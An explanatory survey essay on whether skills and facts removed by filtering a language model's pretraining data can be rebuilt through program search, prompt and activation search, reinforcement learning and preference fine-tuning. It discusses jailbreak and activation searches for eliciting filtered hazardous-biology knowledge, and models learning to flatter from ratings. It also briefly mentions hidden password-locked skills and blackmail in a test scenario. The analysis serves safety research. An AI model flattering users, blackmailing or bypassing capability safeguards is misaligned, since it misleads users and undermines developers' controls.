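A second experiment by the same researchers strengthens this worry. They left four models' weights unchanged and blocked the tokens that begin the names of algorithms, so that a model could not write "Dijkstra". Success rates fell by 23 percentage points on average. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 69.5% to zero on the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two. Blocking the tokens also lowered the models' scores on general tests by a few points, but that can't explain a fall to zero. The knowledge was still in the weights, and 128 trials with feedback did not recover it. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion weights, still solved the Stoer–Wagner problems in 31% and 69% of trials under the same restriction.

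A model trained on filtered data would have neither these models' leftover knowledge nor their trained reluctance, so it could do worse or better than they did.

### Program search with an unfiltered model

Searches that start from a model trained on a broad range of text have found results far beyond textbook algorithms. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They concluded that it excels when a problem can be solved by combining standard ideas in a way nobody has had time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

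AI systems have since solved problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The first, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners never grows faster than some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. OpenAI's model disproved this. The second result is a method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the method takes depends only on how many variables and constraints there are, not on how many digits the numbers have.

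The Hirsch proof runs to 57 pages, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human guidance, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company used an evolutionary loop. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the mathematician Kalai (2026) writes of major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that current models have "limited ability" to make foundational innovations therefore holds at most for models the size of those in their unlearning experiments.

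However, the training data for the models behind these results presumably included most of the relevant mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder, assumes that earlier papers heavily influenced another OpenAI proof, and says that AI-generated proofs often use ideas and strategies from the literature without citing them. In one four-dimensional problem, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one almost exactly, although Georgiev and colleagues had not given it the paper. The system may have rediscovered the construction, or the underlying model may have memorized it during pretraining. That difference is crucial for predicting what a filtered model could do, but the experiment can't settle which explanation is right.

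Pelleriti and colleagues studied how much the search itself contributes. They recorded 121 runs of four program-search systems, with about 10,700 different programs. The winning program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run.

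The researchers then took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using an ordinary optimisation method with 24 tests each. Thirteen of them equalled or beat the best score of the whole run. The researchers also repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs reached a median of 76% of the original score. This suggests that the model could easily produce much of the useful structure once it had the right context, and that later rounds mostly refined it. A filtered model might not produce anything worth refining.

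People who set up a search also put knowledge into it. Gideoni and Risi (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that simple methods equalled or beat elaborate evolutionary systems in every domain they tried. For mathematical bounds, the choice of search space mattered far more than the search algorithm, and subject knowledge in the prompt could make a search look much more efficient than it was. FunSearch also had human help with its cap set program, since the researchers had already written everything except the priority function.

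Even a very small hint can change the outcome. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that must meet a condition about lines. In a grid of q² points, the smallest known sets leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only on the order of q log q, which is roughly a tenth as many when q is about 10,000. The researchers then told it that the smaller size was possible, but not how to reach it. It immediately found sets nearly that small and later matched the best known size. In research on computer systems, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search that stopped improving with a general prompt but got past that point with a targeted hint.

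A filter that removes papers on a subject may also remove the knowledge that a certain result is possible. But a user who knows it is possible can still say so in the prompt, even if they don't know how to achieve it.

### Knowledge that needs reasoning and knowledge that needs observation

Unlike the lock, the scorer for cap sets doesn't require its writer to know a solution. It is a short piece of code that counts points and checks for lines, and anyone who knows the definition can write it without knowing any large cap sets. The largest cap set follows from the definition, so a search needs computing time and good ideas but no further information about the world. A loop of model and checker can therefore find things that nobody knew.

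Reasoning alone cannot produce the year an organisation was founded, and a scorer can confirm the year only if it contains the record. Other facts, such as whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, are not yet recorded anywhere, so the scorer for them has to be an experiment.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What the scorer needs | Main cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from definitions | A fast way to sort a list | A test that anyone can write | Computing, and finding the idea |
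| On record | The founding year of an organisation | The record itself | At most one bit per yes-or-no rating |
| Not yet on record | Whether a new drug works | A trial or other experiment | Time, money and materials |

Using search to recover a recorded fact is a slow way to copy information the scorer already contains. If the fact is unrecorded, a good model can reduce the number of experiments needed by proposing the most likely candidates first, but filtering removes much of the knowledge it would use to judge which candidates are likely.

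Most practical skills mix all three. A doctor calculates a dose with arithmetic, using constants from trials. A simulation of the human body would let a search test treatments without patients, but its builders would have to put the results of many observations into it, so its scores would supply knowledge that the filtering removed. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports clear gains in several sciences from adding literature research to program evolution, and argues that a language model's own knowledge is unlikely to be enough for substantial advances in those sciences.

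A model may also fail to find knowledge that follows from definitions. Strassen's algorithm follows from the rules of arithmetic, but mathematicians had multiplied matrices for about a century before Strassen published it in 1969. Whether a model can recover such knowledge after filtering depends on how well it reasons, so the filter should become less effective as models improve. Better reasoning weakens a filter on arbitrary facts much less.

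### Evolving pictures by choosing them

In interactive evolution, a person scores candidates by picking the ones they like. Picbreeder, a website for evolving images, let users continue from pictures that others had bred, partly because people get tired after a few rounds. Older systems used a hand-designed method to turn numbers into images. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) instead used trained image generators, one each for shoes, faces and chairs.

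Each generator turns a list of 20 numbers into a picture. The user sees 20 pictures and selects those with a wanted feature, such as the right heel. For the next round, the software keeps the selected pictures, makes new ones by mixing and altering the numbers behind them, and adds at least two random ones. The researchers asked 16 volunteers to recreate a shoe and a face, with at least ten rounds for each. The shoes were fairly close to their targets, many of them within a few rounds. Volunteers usually reproduced only a few characteristics of the faces.

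Bontrager and colleagues point out that people are less fussy about the differences between similar shoes. Another likely reason is that the volunteers chose their target shoe from pictures the generator had made, so some list of 20 numbers would certainly reproduce it. The target faces were photographs from elsewhere, and the face generator may have been unable to produce some of them.

The user's choices only guide the search, and nearly everything that makes the final image look like a shoe comes from the generator's training. Marking each of 20 pictures as kept or dropped gives at most 20 bits per round, or 200 bits in ten rounds. That is enough to set 20 numbers fairly precisely, but describing even a 64 by 64 colour image pixel by pixel takes about 98,000 bits.

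The search can only find pictures that the generator can already make, so a user of the shoe generator can never breed a face. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that long evolution pushed the numbers outside the range used to train the generator, and they blame this for the visual flaws that built up in later rounds. A more general generator could make more pictures but would take more rounds to steer.

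Partial credit can mislead here too. Bontrager and colleagues cite studies in which people who tried to evolve a particular image often failed. This may be because the intermediate images need not look like the target, so a user who always picks the closest match discards the ones that would have led to it.

*Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (Hall and Yaman, 2024) combined several participants' ratings and obtained highly attractive art, but its generator had already been trained to make art. A more informative test would let users evolve pictures with Ren and colleagues' generator, which was trained on almost no art. Users might get something like a painting by selecting for flat colours and rough textures, which also occur in photographs. Nobody appears to have published such an attempt.

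### Searching for prompts

A search over prompts can succeed by finding a prompt that draws out something the weights already contain, or by putting the missing knowledge into the prompt itself. GEPA, one of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, has a language model write plain-language lessons from earlier attempts, which guide the next version. If a physician explained every mistake that a filtered medical model made, the evolved prompt could, after enough rounds, amount to a page of medical notes.

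If a jailbreak search finds wording that contains no medical facts, and the model then answers hundreds of unrelated medical questions correctly, the facts must already have been in its weights because refusal training had not removed them. A filtered model may stop refusing but still lack the facts to answer correctly. A scorer that checks only for compliance would count "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", an example from Rathi and Radford, as a success, so a jailbreak test on a filtered model has to grade correctness as well.

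O'Brien and colleagues ran searches of this general kind on their models, whose training data had been filtered to remove hazardous biology. In one test, they put example questions and answers in the prompt. In another, they ran an automated search for added text that would raise scores. They also searched for adjustments to the model's internal activations that made it answer a small set of separate questions correctly, then checked whether the same adjustments helped on the exam. An activation search requires the model's weights and uses more information than a score, because it can calculate the direction of each adjustment.

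The filtered models resisted the prompt searches fairly well. With example questions in the prompt, they scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice exam but above models protected by circuit breaking. The activation search was "surprisingly effective" on this exam, but it did not succeed on the stricter version, which presents each answer separately so that the model can't compare the options.

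O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the activation search taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. This is plausible, because an adjustment tuned to score well may find patterns that remained in the answer options after the researchers removed the easily guessed questions. If the search had uncovered real knowledge of biology, at least some of it should have shown up on the stricter test.

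The negative result is more convincing because the activation search used different questions from the exam, so it could not encode the exam answers in the activations. Any improvement on the exam had to come from knowledge in the weights or from habits that help with questions in general, and the stricter test mostly rules out those habits. A separate search for each exam question would have reached higher scores, but they would have shown nothing about the model because the scorer would have needed the answers.

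However, the exam mostly tests specific facts, which a search without an informed scorer is least able to rebuild. The results provide little evidence about skills that a model could assemble from what the filter left. To test such skills, researchers could run a program search on a model pretrained on data without sorting algorithms, once with a scorer that gives partial credit and once with a scorer that only passes or fails each program. They would also need to run the same search on an unfiltered model and keep the removed ideas out of the hints and starting programs. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

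## Reinforcement learning and preference fine-tuning of missing skills

Best-of-n sampling and evolutionary search usually leave the model's weights unchanged, so the model is no more likely to succeed on later attempts. Reinforcement learning changes the weights after a success, which makes similar answers more likely. A filtered medical model that answers a question correctly once in 10,000 tries could learn to answer it correctly most of the time. But training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one, so the outcome depends heavily on how often the model succeeds at the start.

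### How a score changes the weights

Most of the experiments below use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training compares each answer with the others in the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for an answer's "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest:

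A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The training step then moves the weights in the direction

Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

where π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y_i to question x, and ∇ marks the change in the weights that raises its logarithm fastest.

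If one answer in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. The update therefore raises the probability of the right answer strongly and lowers that of each wrong one slightly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question, however much compute it used to generate the answers.

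If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance of at least one right answer in a group of 16 is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%, so only one group in 625 provides any training signal. A run with 100,000 such groups would need 1.6 million answers and yield about 160 useful groups. That is wasteful but feasible for a small model, and it becomes less wasteful as training raises the success rate. At one success in 100, about 15% of groups provide a signal. If the model starts at one success in a billion, the same 1.6 million answers will almost certainly include no successes.

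When different questions need the same skill, rewarding success on one makes success on the others more likely. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that had to learn to change their approach after they failed in a game. Every successful group strengthened the same mechanism, whichever rule of the game it involved. Arbitrary facts don't share a mechanism like this, so a filtered model that happens to guess one drug's brand name is no more likely to guess the next one.

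### Why zero stays zero

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, partly so that training doesn't ruin the model's fluency. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give an objective that amounts to maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before training, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model could adjust the probability of every answer freely, the best it could do is

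π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β is 0.1, the factor for a right answer is e^10, or about 22,000. After rescaling, a success rate of one in 10,000 becomes 69% and one in a million becomes 2.2%. A success rate of zero stays at zero, whatever the factor. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, makes the same point and adds that limited sampling can narrow the range of answers that appear during training.

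The formula alone is hardly a barrier, because softmax gives every possible answer a probability above zero. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to about 485 million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into 99.8%. In practice, training must sample a right answer before it can make that answer more likely, so "zero" means too rare to appear in a feasible number of attempts.

The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on questions the model sometimes gets right can improve its answers to questions it has failed on every attempt. A loop could rebuild part of a filtered skill this way without any new text.

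### How much leaked text is enough

Nobody appears to have published such a test on a model pretrained without a real subject like medicine. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran the closest controlled equivalent, with arithmetic word problems. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated problems. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it, and the same arithmetic can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

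In the main experiment, the models learned from zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems, all with just two operations, made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems with up to 20 operations, half about zoos and half about schools. A test solution counted as correct only if every step and the final number were right, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely.

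Models pretrained on data with no school problems, or only 0.1%, failed to apply their arithmetic to such problems, even with 128 attempts at each. When school problems made up at least 1% of the data, reinforcement learning succeeded, including on problems with 20 operations. It raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts by up to 60 percentage points.

All the models received the same extra information in this stage: the school questions and a scorer that had the answers. For the models with little or no exposure, rewards never rose during training, which is consistent with their almost never producing a correct solution to reinforce. These models had already learned all the arithmetic from the zoo problems and lacked only the setting and its vocabulary, which they didn't learn from scores alone.

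The experiment probably overstates the barrier for a real filtered model. These models were trained only on word problems, so the training data for the one with no school problems probably never included a word like "teacher". If medical text were filtered out of a language model's training data, the remaining novels and biology lessons would still mention hearts, kidneys and hospitals.

The 1% threshold doesn't apply directly to real filters either. One per cent of this training set is about 100 million tokens, a thousand times as much as the medical text that brought Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model level with an unfiltered one. Large language models also learn many subjects that make up far less than 1% of their training data. A filter that reduces its target to 0.1% of the corpus may therefore still leave more than enough for a large model to learn it.

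The kind of text that gets through the filter also matters. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining, but this time they had 2 to 20 operations. After reinforcement learning, the models did well on school problems even when that training used only zoo problems. By analogy, a handful of complete case reports might help a filtered medical model more than the same amount of text naming organs and symptoms.

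Document filters have an advantage here because they tend to remove texts that are mostly about the target domain and miss passing mentions. The text they miss probably resembles the two-operation problems more than the full range, but there can be a lot of it, as in Rathi and Radford's corpus.

Reinforcement learning also needs practice questions from the target domain. When school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data and were all simple, reinforcement learning with few or no school problems hardly helped. With 10% school problems in the reinforcement learning data (about 20,000), the share solved within 128 attempts rose by more than 76 percentage points. A computer can generate arithmetic questions and check the answers, but somebody would have to write medical questions or find an existing exam.

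Filtering has a related weakness in ordinary training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that filtering out a domain delays the capability, which returns with a few per cent of the domain text that a model trained from scratch needs. One test used a 7-billion-weight model that had seen only 3% of the usual documents on the programming language Rust. This result concerns training on the missing text rather than on scores, but it suggests that a small amount of text that gets past the filter helps a model more if the model is already good at everything else.

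### Practice at the edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues also tested which practice problems help most. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations in three settings, then tried reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths.

The best practice problems had 11 to 14 operations. They were longer than any the model had seen, but it could solve some of them within 128 attempts. Practising on them raised the share of longer problems it could solve within 128 attempts by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model had almost never solved. When the model practised on problems with 17 to 20 operations, it had hardly any successes to learn from, and it had little left to learn from short problems. On problems with up to 10 operations, training made the model more reliable on the first attempt but did not increase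 how many it could solve within 128.

Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". The scorer had the answers, but the model received no worked solutions to longer problems. It could already do the individual steps and learned to chain more of them together. This is a fairly clear case of assembly because the test checks every step.

Reinforcement learning may help most when a filter has removed most, but not all, of a skill. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in the pretraining data. On the longest test problems, reinforcement learning had the largest effect, more than 22 points, when harder problems made up a fifth of that data. The gain was small for models that had seen no harder problems, and models that had seen many had less room to improve.

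Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting the model regularly during training, because problems that were too hard at first come within reach as it improves. An evaluator who finds that a filtered model fails every difficult question should therefore test easier ones too. If the model sometimes gets those right, someone could train it on those first and then on harder ones.

### Sharpening or building

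Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) argues that current methods mostly improve abilities the base model already has. The trained models did much better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up when both got many attempts.

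Later experiments found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) selected 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and almost a quarter of its individual attempts were correct. The paper adds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a trained model led its original version by 2.1 points on the first attempt but fell behind at 64 attempts. The test had only 30 problems, so the first-attempt lead amounts to less than one problem.

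By contrast, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions without showing it combinations of them. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine the functions, and this ability carried over to new combinations.

Zhang and colleagues think the two sides tested different kinds of problems. Standard maths and coding problems are well represented in pretraining data, so a model given enough attempts can already solve most of the ones it ever will. Invented functions are not in the data, so the model has room to improve on them.

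*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) develops this into a set of predictions. According to Qu, whether reinforcement learning adds anything depends on the model's coverage before training and on whether it already has the building-block skills. Qu estimates coverage by sampling as many complete solutions as the budget allows. To measure the skills, Qu tests each one separately and takes the lowest score, because one missing step can ruin a solution. The combinations of coverage and skills give three regimes.

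| Regime | Complete solutions before training | Building-block skills | What reinforcement learning can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Turn up in sampling | Present | Make them much more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or never seen | Present | Teach the combination, if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or never seen | At least one missing | Very little, until someone supplies the missing skill |

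A filtered medical model could be in different regimes for different questions.

Qu tested the idea on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 41826 into 18264 and then 48264. Each test problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Qu varied what each model learned beforehand, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights.

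| Learned before reinforcement learning | First attempt, before | First attempt, after | Within 64 attempts, before | Within 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving digits, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
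| Both operations, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

The model that had learned the two operations separately performed each perfectly on request but never combined them correctly, so training had no successes to reinforce. A hundred worked examples gave it enough successes to start from. The examples, rather than the scores, supplied the small amount of information it was missing.

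Gemma 3, a Google model with 1 billion weights, behaved differently. It too had learned both operations separately, and it failed all 64 attempts at each of the 150 test problems, 9,600 in total. After reinforcement learning, which trained it on scores alone, it got 48% right on the first attempt. Qu found that, before this training, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 tries. That could mean as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, or one in about 21,000. An evaluator who stopped after the 9,600 failures would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

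Tests of building-block skills can also miss abilities that a model has. The models that had learned only to move digits, and then saw 300 combined examples, still scored 1% or less when Qu tested them on addition alone, even though they must have been adding within their successful solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing the separate skills predicts more than coverage does, and they involve only small models and a toy task. They are at least a reason to measure both the separate skills and coverage in a filtered model.

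Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's recall of facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training was more likely to correct an answer when the original model had produced the right one more often. Training also brought out some facts that had not appeared in any of the initial samples. A model can rarely work out such facts, so most of them were presumably in the weights already, like the hidden skills of password-locked models. If a filter had kept these facts out of pretraining, reinforcement learning would have had nothing to bring out.

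### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, derive how much the starting model limits what training on scores can achieve. They study a simplified language model in which every question has only one right answer. The answer is N tokens long, with k options for each token, and the scorer checks only the complete answer.

Suppose that the original model gives the right answer to a question with probability α. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a form of reinforcement learning can bring the error rate on such questions down to ε with about

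(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored answers. The margin γ measures how clearly the right next token stands out from the others in the model's internal representation. If α is one in 10,000, the cost is in the tens of thousands, multiplied by 1/γ². But if the original model does no better than guessing, α is 1/k^N, and the cost grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

A model usually does well on some questions and badly on others, so its average success rate doesn't determine how much training it needs. To get the overall error below 5%, training has to handle all but the hardest 5% of questions, so the amount needed depends on how probable the right answers are at that cutoff. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this probability the likelihood quantile. They prove that, in the worst case, the training needed by any method that learns from right-or-wrong scores grows at least roughly in proportion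 to one over this quantile. A filter lowers the probability of right answers across the whole target domain, so in their theoretical setting recovery would take more training even if general exam scores stayed the same.

The barrier disappears if the scorer checks the answer after every token, because the number of scored attempts needed grows roughly with N times k instead of k^N. But as with the combination lock, such a scorer effectively contains the answer, so anyone could extract it without a language model.

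These are worst-case results for a model with fixed internal features and one acceptable answer per question. Real skills have many acceptable solutions, and what a model learns from one problem often helps with another. That is how Zhang and colleagues' model got from 14 operations to 20. The exponential scaling is most realistic for long answers that contain arbitrary facts, which have no structure to exploit.

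### Rewards for partial progress

Partial credit helps in reinforcement learning for the same reason as in evolutionary search. Clay and colleagues tested this on one problem from AIME, an American maths competition. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation, and the answer is 117. They started from three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how often each got the answer right.

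| Starting model | Before training | After right-or-wrong rewards | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unchanged | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit made a very large difference to the unchanged model, but it also supplied a lot of information about the solution. Clay and colleagues had listed five milestones on the way to the correct answer, and a second, larger language model gave points for each one a response reached, so the scorer had an outline of the solution. It also gave 0.6 for the answer 118, which results from a specific mistake, counting one pair twice.

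Clay and colleagues' results support the claim that detailed rewards can increase behaviour that a model already produces occasionally. This is weaker than their conclusion that such rewards can teach behaviour the model had almost no chance of producing before. In their first task, the unchanged model already solved the problem once in 26 tries, and the version that started at 0% stayed there. The pattern was the same in a second task, where models had to produce a particular film quotation and received partial credit based on how many letters were wrong. A model that started at 0.5% reached 49% with partial credit and 10% without it. A larger model that had never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples stayed at zero both with and without partial credit, although the partial-credit scorer contained the entire quotation.

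The version trained away from the maths solution is a poor stand-in for a filtered model, because the researchers actively suppressed the right answer, 117. With partial credit, this version's average reward rose to about 0.6, and 0.6 is the reward for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118. The model may have relearned nearly the whole solution while still avoiding 117. If so, a test that checked only the final answer would have missed nearly everything it regained.

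### Teachers, novelty bonuses and tools

Another way to deal with groups in which every answer fails is to show the model a few solutions. Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers to each practice problem to find which problems a model could barely solve and which it couldn't solve at all. They chose ten of each kind near the boundary, had a teacher model write worked solutions, and briefly trained the model on those 20. Then they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

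Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points. Before training, the five models had failed a combined 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. Afterwards, they could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before.

Each model's extra information was at most 60 worked solutions to problems that were not in the tests. Sixty solutions can't contain the methods for hundreds of problems, so most of the improvement must have come from mathematics that the models had already learned. Some of the improvement may not have been new ability. One of the five, a DeepSeek model built for long mathematical reasoning, got only 15% of a standard set of maths problems right on its first attempt before training. Such models normally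 do far better, so the test conditions may have cut its answers short, and the training may partly have taught it to finish in time. A filtered model would not have the same knowledge to draw on, so it would probably need many more demonstrations.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no teacher. It adds a bonus to the reward of any answer that differs from the others in its group, as measured by the model's internal activations. Because the bonus varies between answers, the advantages are not all zero even when every answer is wrong, so training still pushes the model to try something else. On AIME problems, the model trained this way needed 80 attempts to match what ordinary GRPO achieved with 256.

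The only outside knowledge of the subject that this method adds comes from the scorer's verdicts. It relies on the model's ability to tell which answers are meaningfully different, which comes from pretraining. A model that has never learned any medicine might not distinguish two approaches to a diagnosis from two nonsensical answers, so the bonus could be least useful in the domain that the filter removed.

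Agents can act several times before answering, and may get the extra information from their surroundings. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions need two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first has to find the director's name. Given up to 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the original model solved 77.

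Zhai and colleagues present this as a real expansion of what the model can do, based on five questions gained and one lost. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Their analysis suggests that training mainly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used. In any case, the search tool returned paragraphs containing the facts, so the model learned to use documents better rather than recovering knowledge that its training data lacked.

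### What a preference pair can carry

In preference fine-tuning, the missing text can enter through the training examples themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO. It turns the formula for the optimum around. If training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then the change in probability reveals the reward, apart from a term that is the same for every answer to the question. That term cancels out when one compares two answers, so DPO can train directly on pairs, without a separate reward model. The loss to minimise is

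L = −log s( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

The answers in this formula need not come from the model. Suppose a filtered medical model writes two answers about bone cysts, one calling them bacteria and the other calling them a virus. A doctor who picks the less bad answer adds at most one bit of information, and neither answer contains a correct definition for training to reinforce. But if the doctor writes a third answer with the correct definition and marks it as preferred, training raises the probability of the doctor's words token by token, much as ordinary fine-tuning on the same text would.

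A 200-word answer has about 270 tokens. At two bits of new information per token, it carries about 540 bits, while a choice between two existing answers carries one. Around 370 such answers would contain 100,000 tokens, the amount of medical text that restored Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model. DPO would probably need more answers, because it can also reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely, without teaching the model much of the preferred one. Clay and colleagues cite earlier work showing that DPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that were already likely.

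Training on preference pairs the model writes itself works more like ordinary reinforcement learning. It can make a leaked fact or a rare correct solution much more common, but it can't introduce a drug name that never appears in the answers.

If a developer uses an unfiltered model to write preferred answers for a filtered one, some of those answers may contain material that the filter was supposed to keep out. The developer would have to apply the filter to the preference data as well as to the pretraining data.

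## Rebuilding tendencies such as flattery or toxicity through ratings

Flattery is much harder to find in preference data than drug names, which a developer can check for with a word list. A flattering answer may contain only ordinary words, and the people who prefer it may not realise why. A model can therefore learn to flatter from ratings even if no one described flattery or wanted it.

For this reason, tendencies are probably the easiest thing for feedback to rebuild after filtering, but the evidence is indirect. Some researchers have filtered toxic or harmful text out of pretraining data and found little lasting benefit. Others have found that ratings can produce unwanted behaviour in models trained on ordinary data. Nobody appears to have filtered a tendency out of pretraining data and then tried to bring it back with ratings alone.

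### Why a tendency takes so little feedback

Suppose that users who see two answers pick the more flattering one 55% of the time. Each choice carries less than a hundredth of a bit about this preference, but 800 choices carry about six bits in total and are usually enough to detect it. Three tokens of a medical textbook carry the same amount, assuming two new bits per token. Six bits are still plenty to set how much a model flatters, because the degree of flattery is roughly a single quantity that affects every answer.

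The model also has very little to learn to become flattering, because novels, letters and reviews are full of compliments. A model that had never seen a compliment would struggle to write even a thank-you note. If one answer in 20 is flattering, 56% of groups of 16 answers include at least one for training to reinforce, compared with 0.16% for a medical answer that appears once in 10,000 tries. Rewarding praise for a poem also makes praise for a business plan more likely, because the two are similar.

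Some tendencies also require knowledge or skill. Praising a physicist's paper convincingly takes some knowledge of physics, and deceiving a user throughout a long task takes planning. Ratings can easily make a model more inclined to do these things, but a model that lacks the necessary knowledge or skill will do them badly.

Selecting training data can give a model a tendency that isn't visible in the text. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They estimated how much each number would push the model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite, and used the estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of training. This changed which animal the models named. Thumbs-up ratings couldn't do the same, because the estimates required access to the model's weights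 and a target chosen in advance. Still, the result means a developer can't rule out a tendency by reading the training data.

Developers have run into a similar problem when filtering fine-tuning data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report that removing examples of unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly poorly. Two of the traits they studied in Google's Gemini were confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe earlier work in which negative emotion and political censorship passed from one model to another even after researchers removed the obvious examples.

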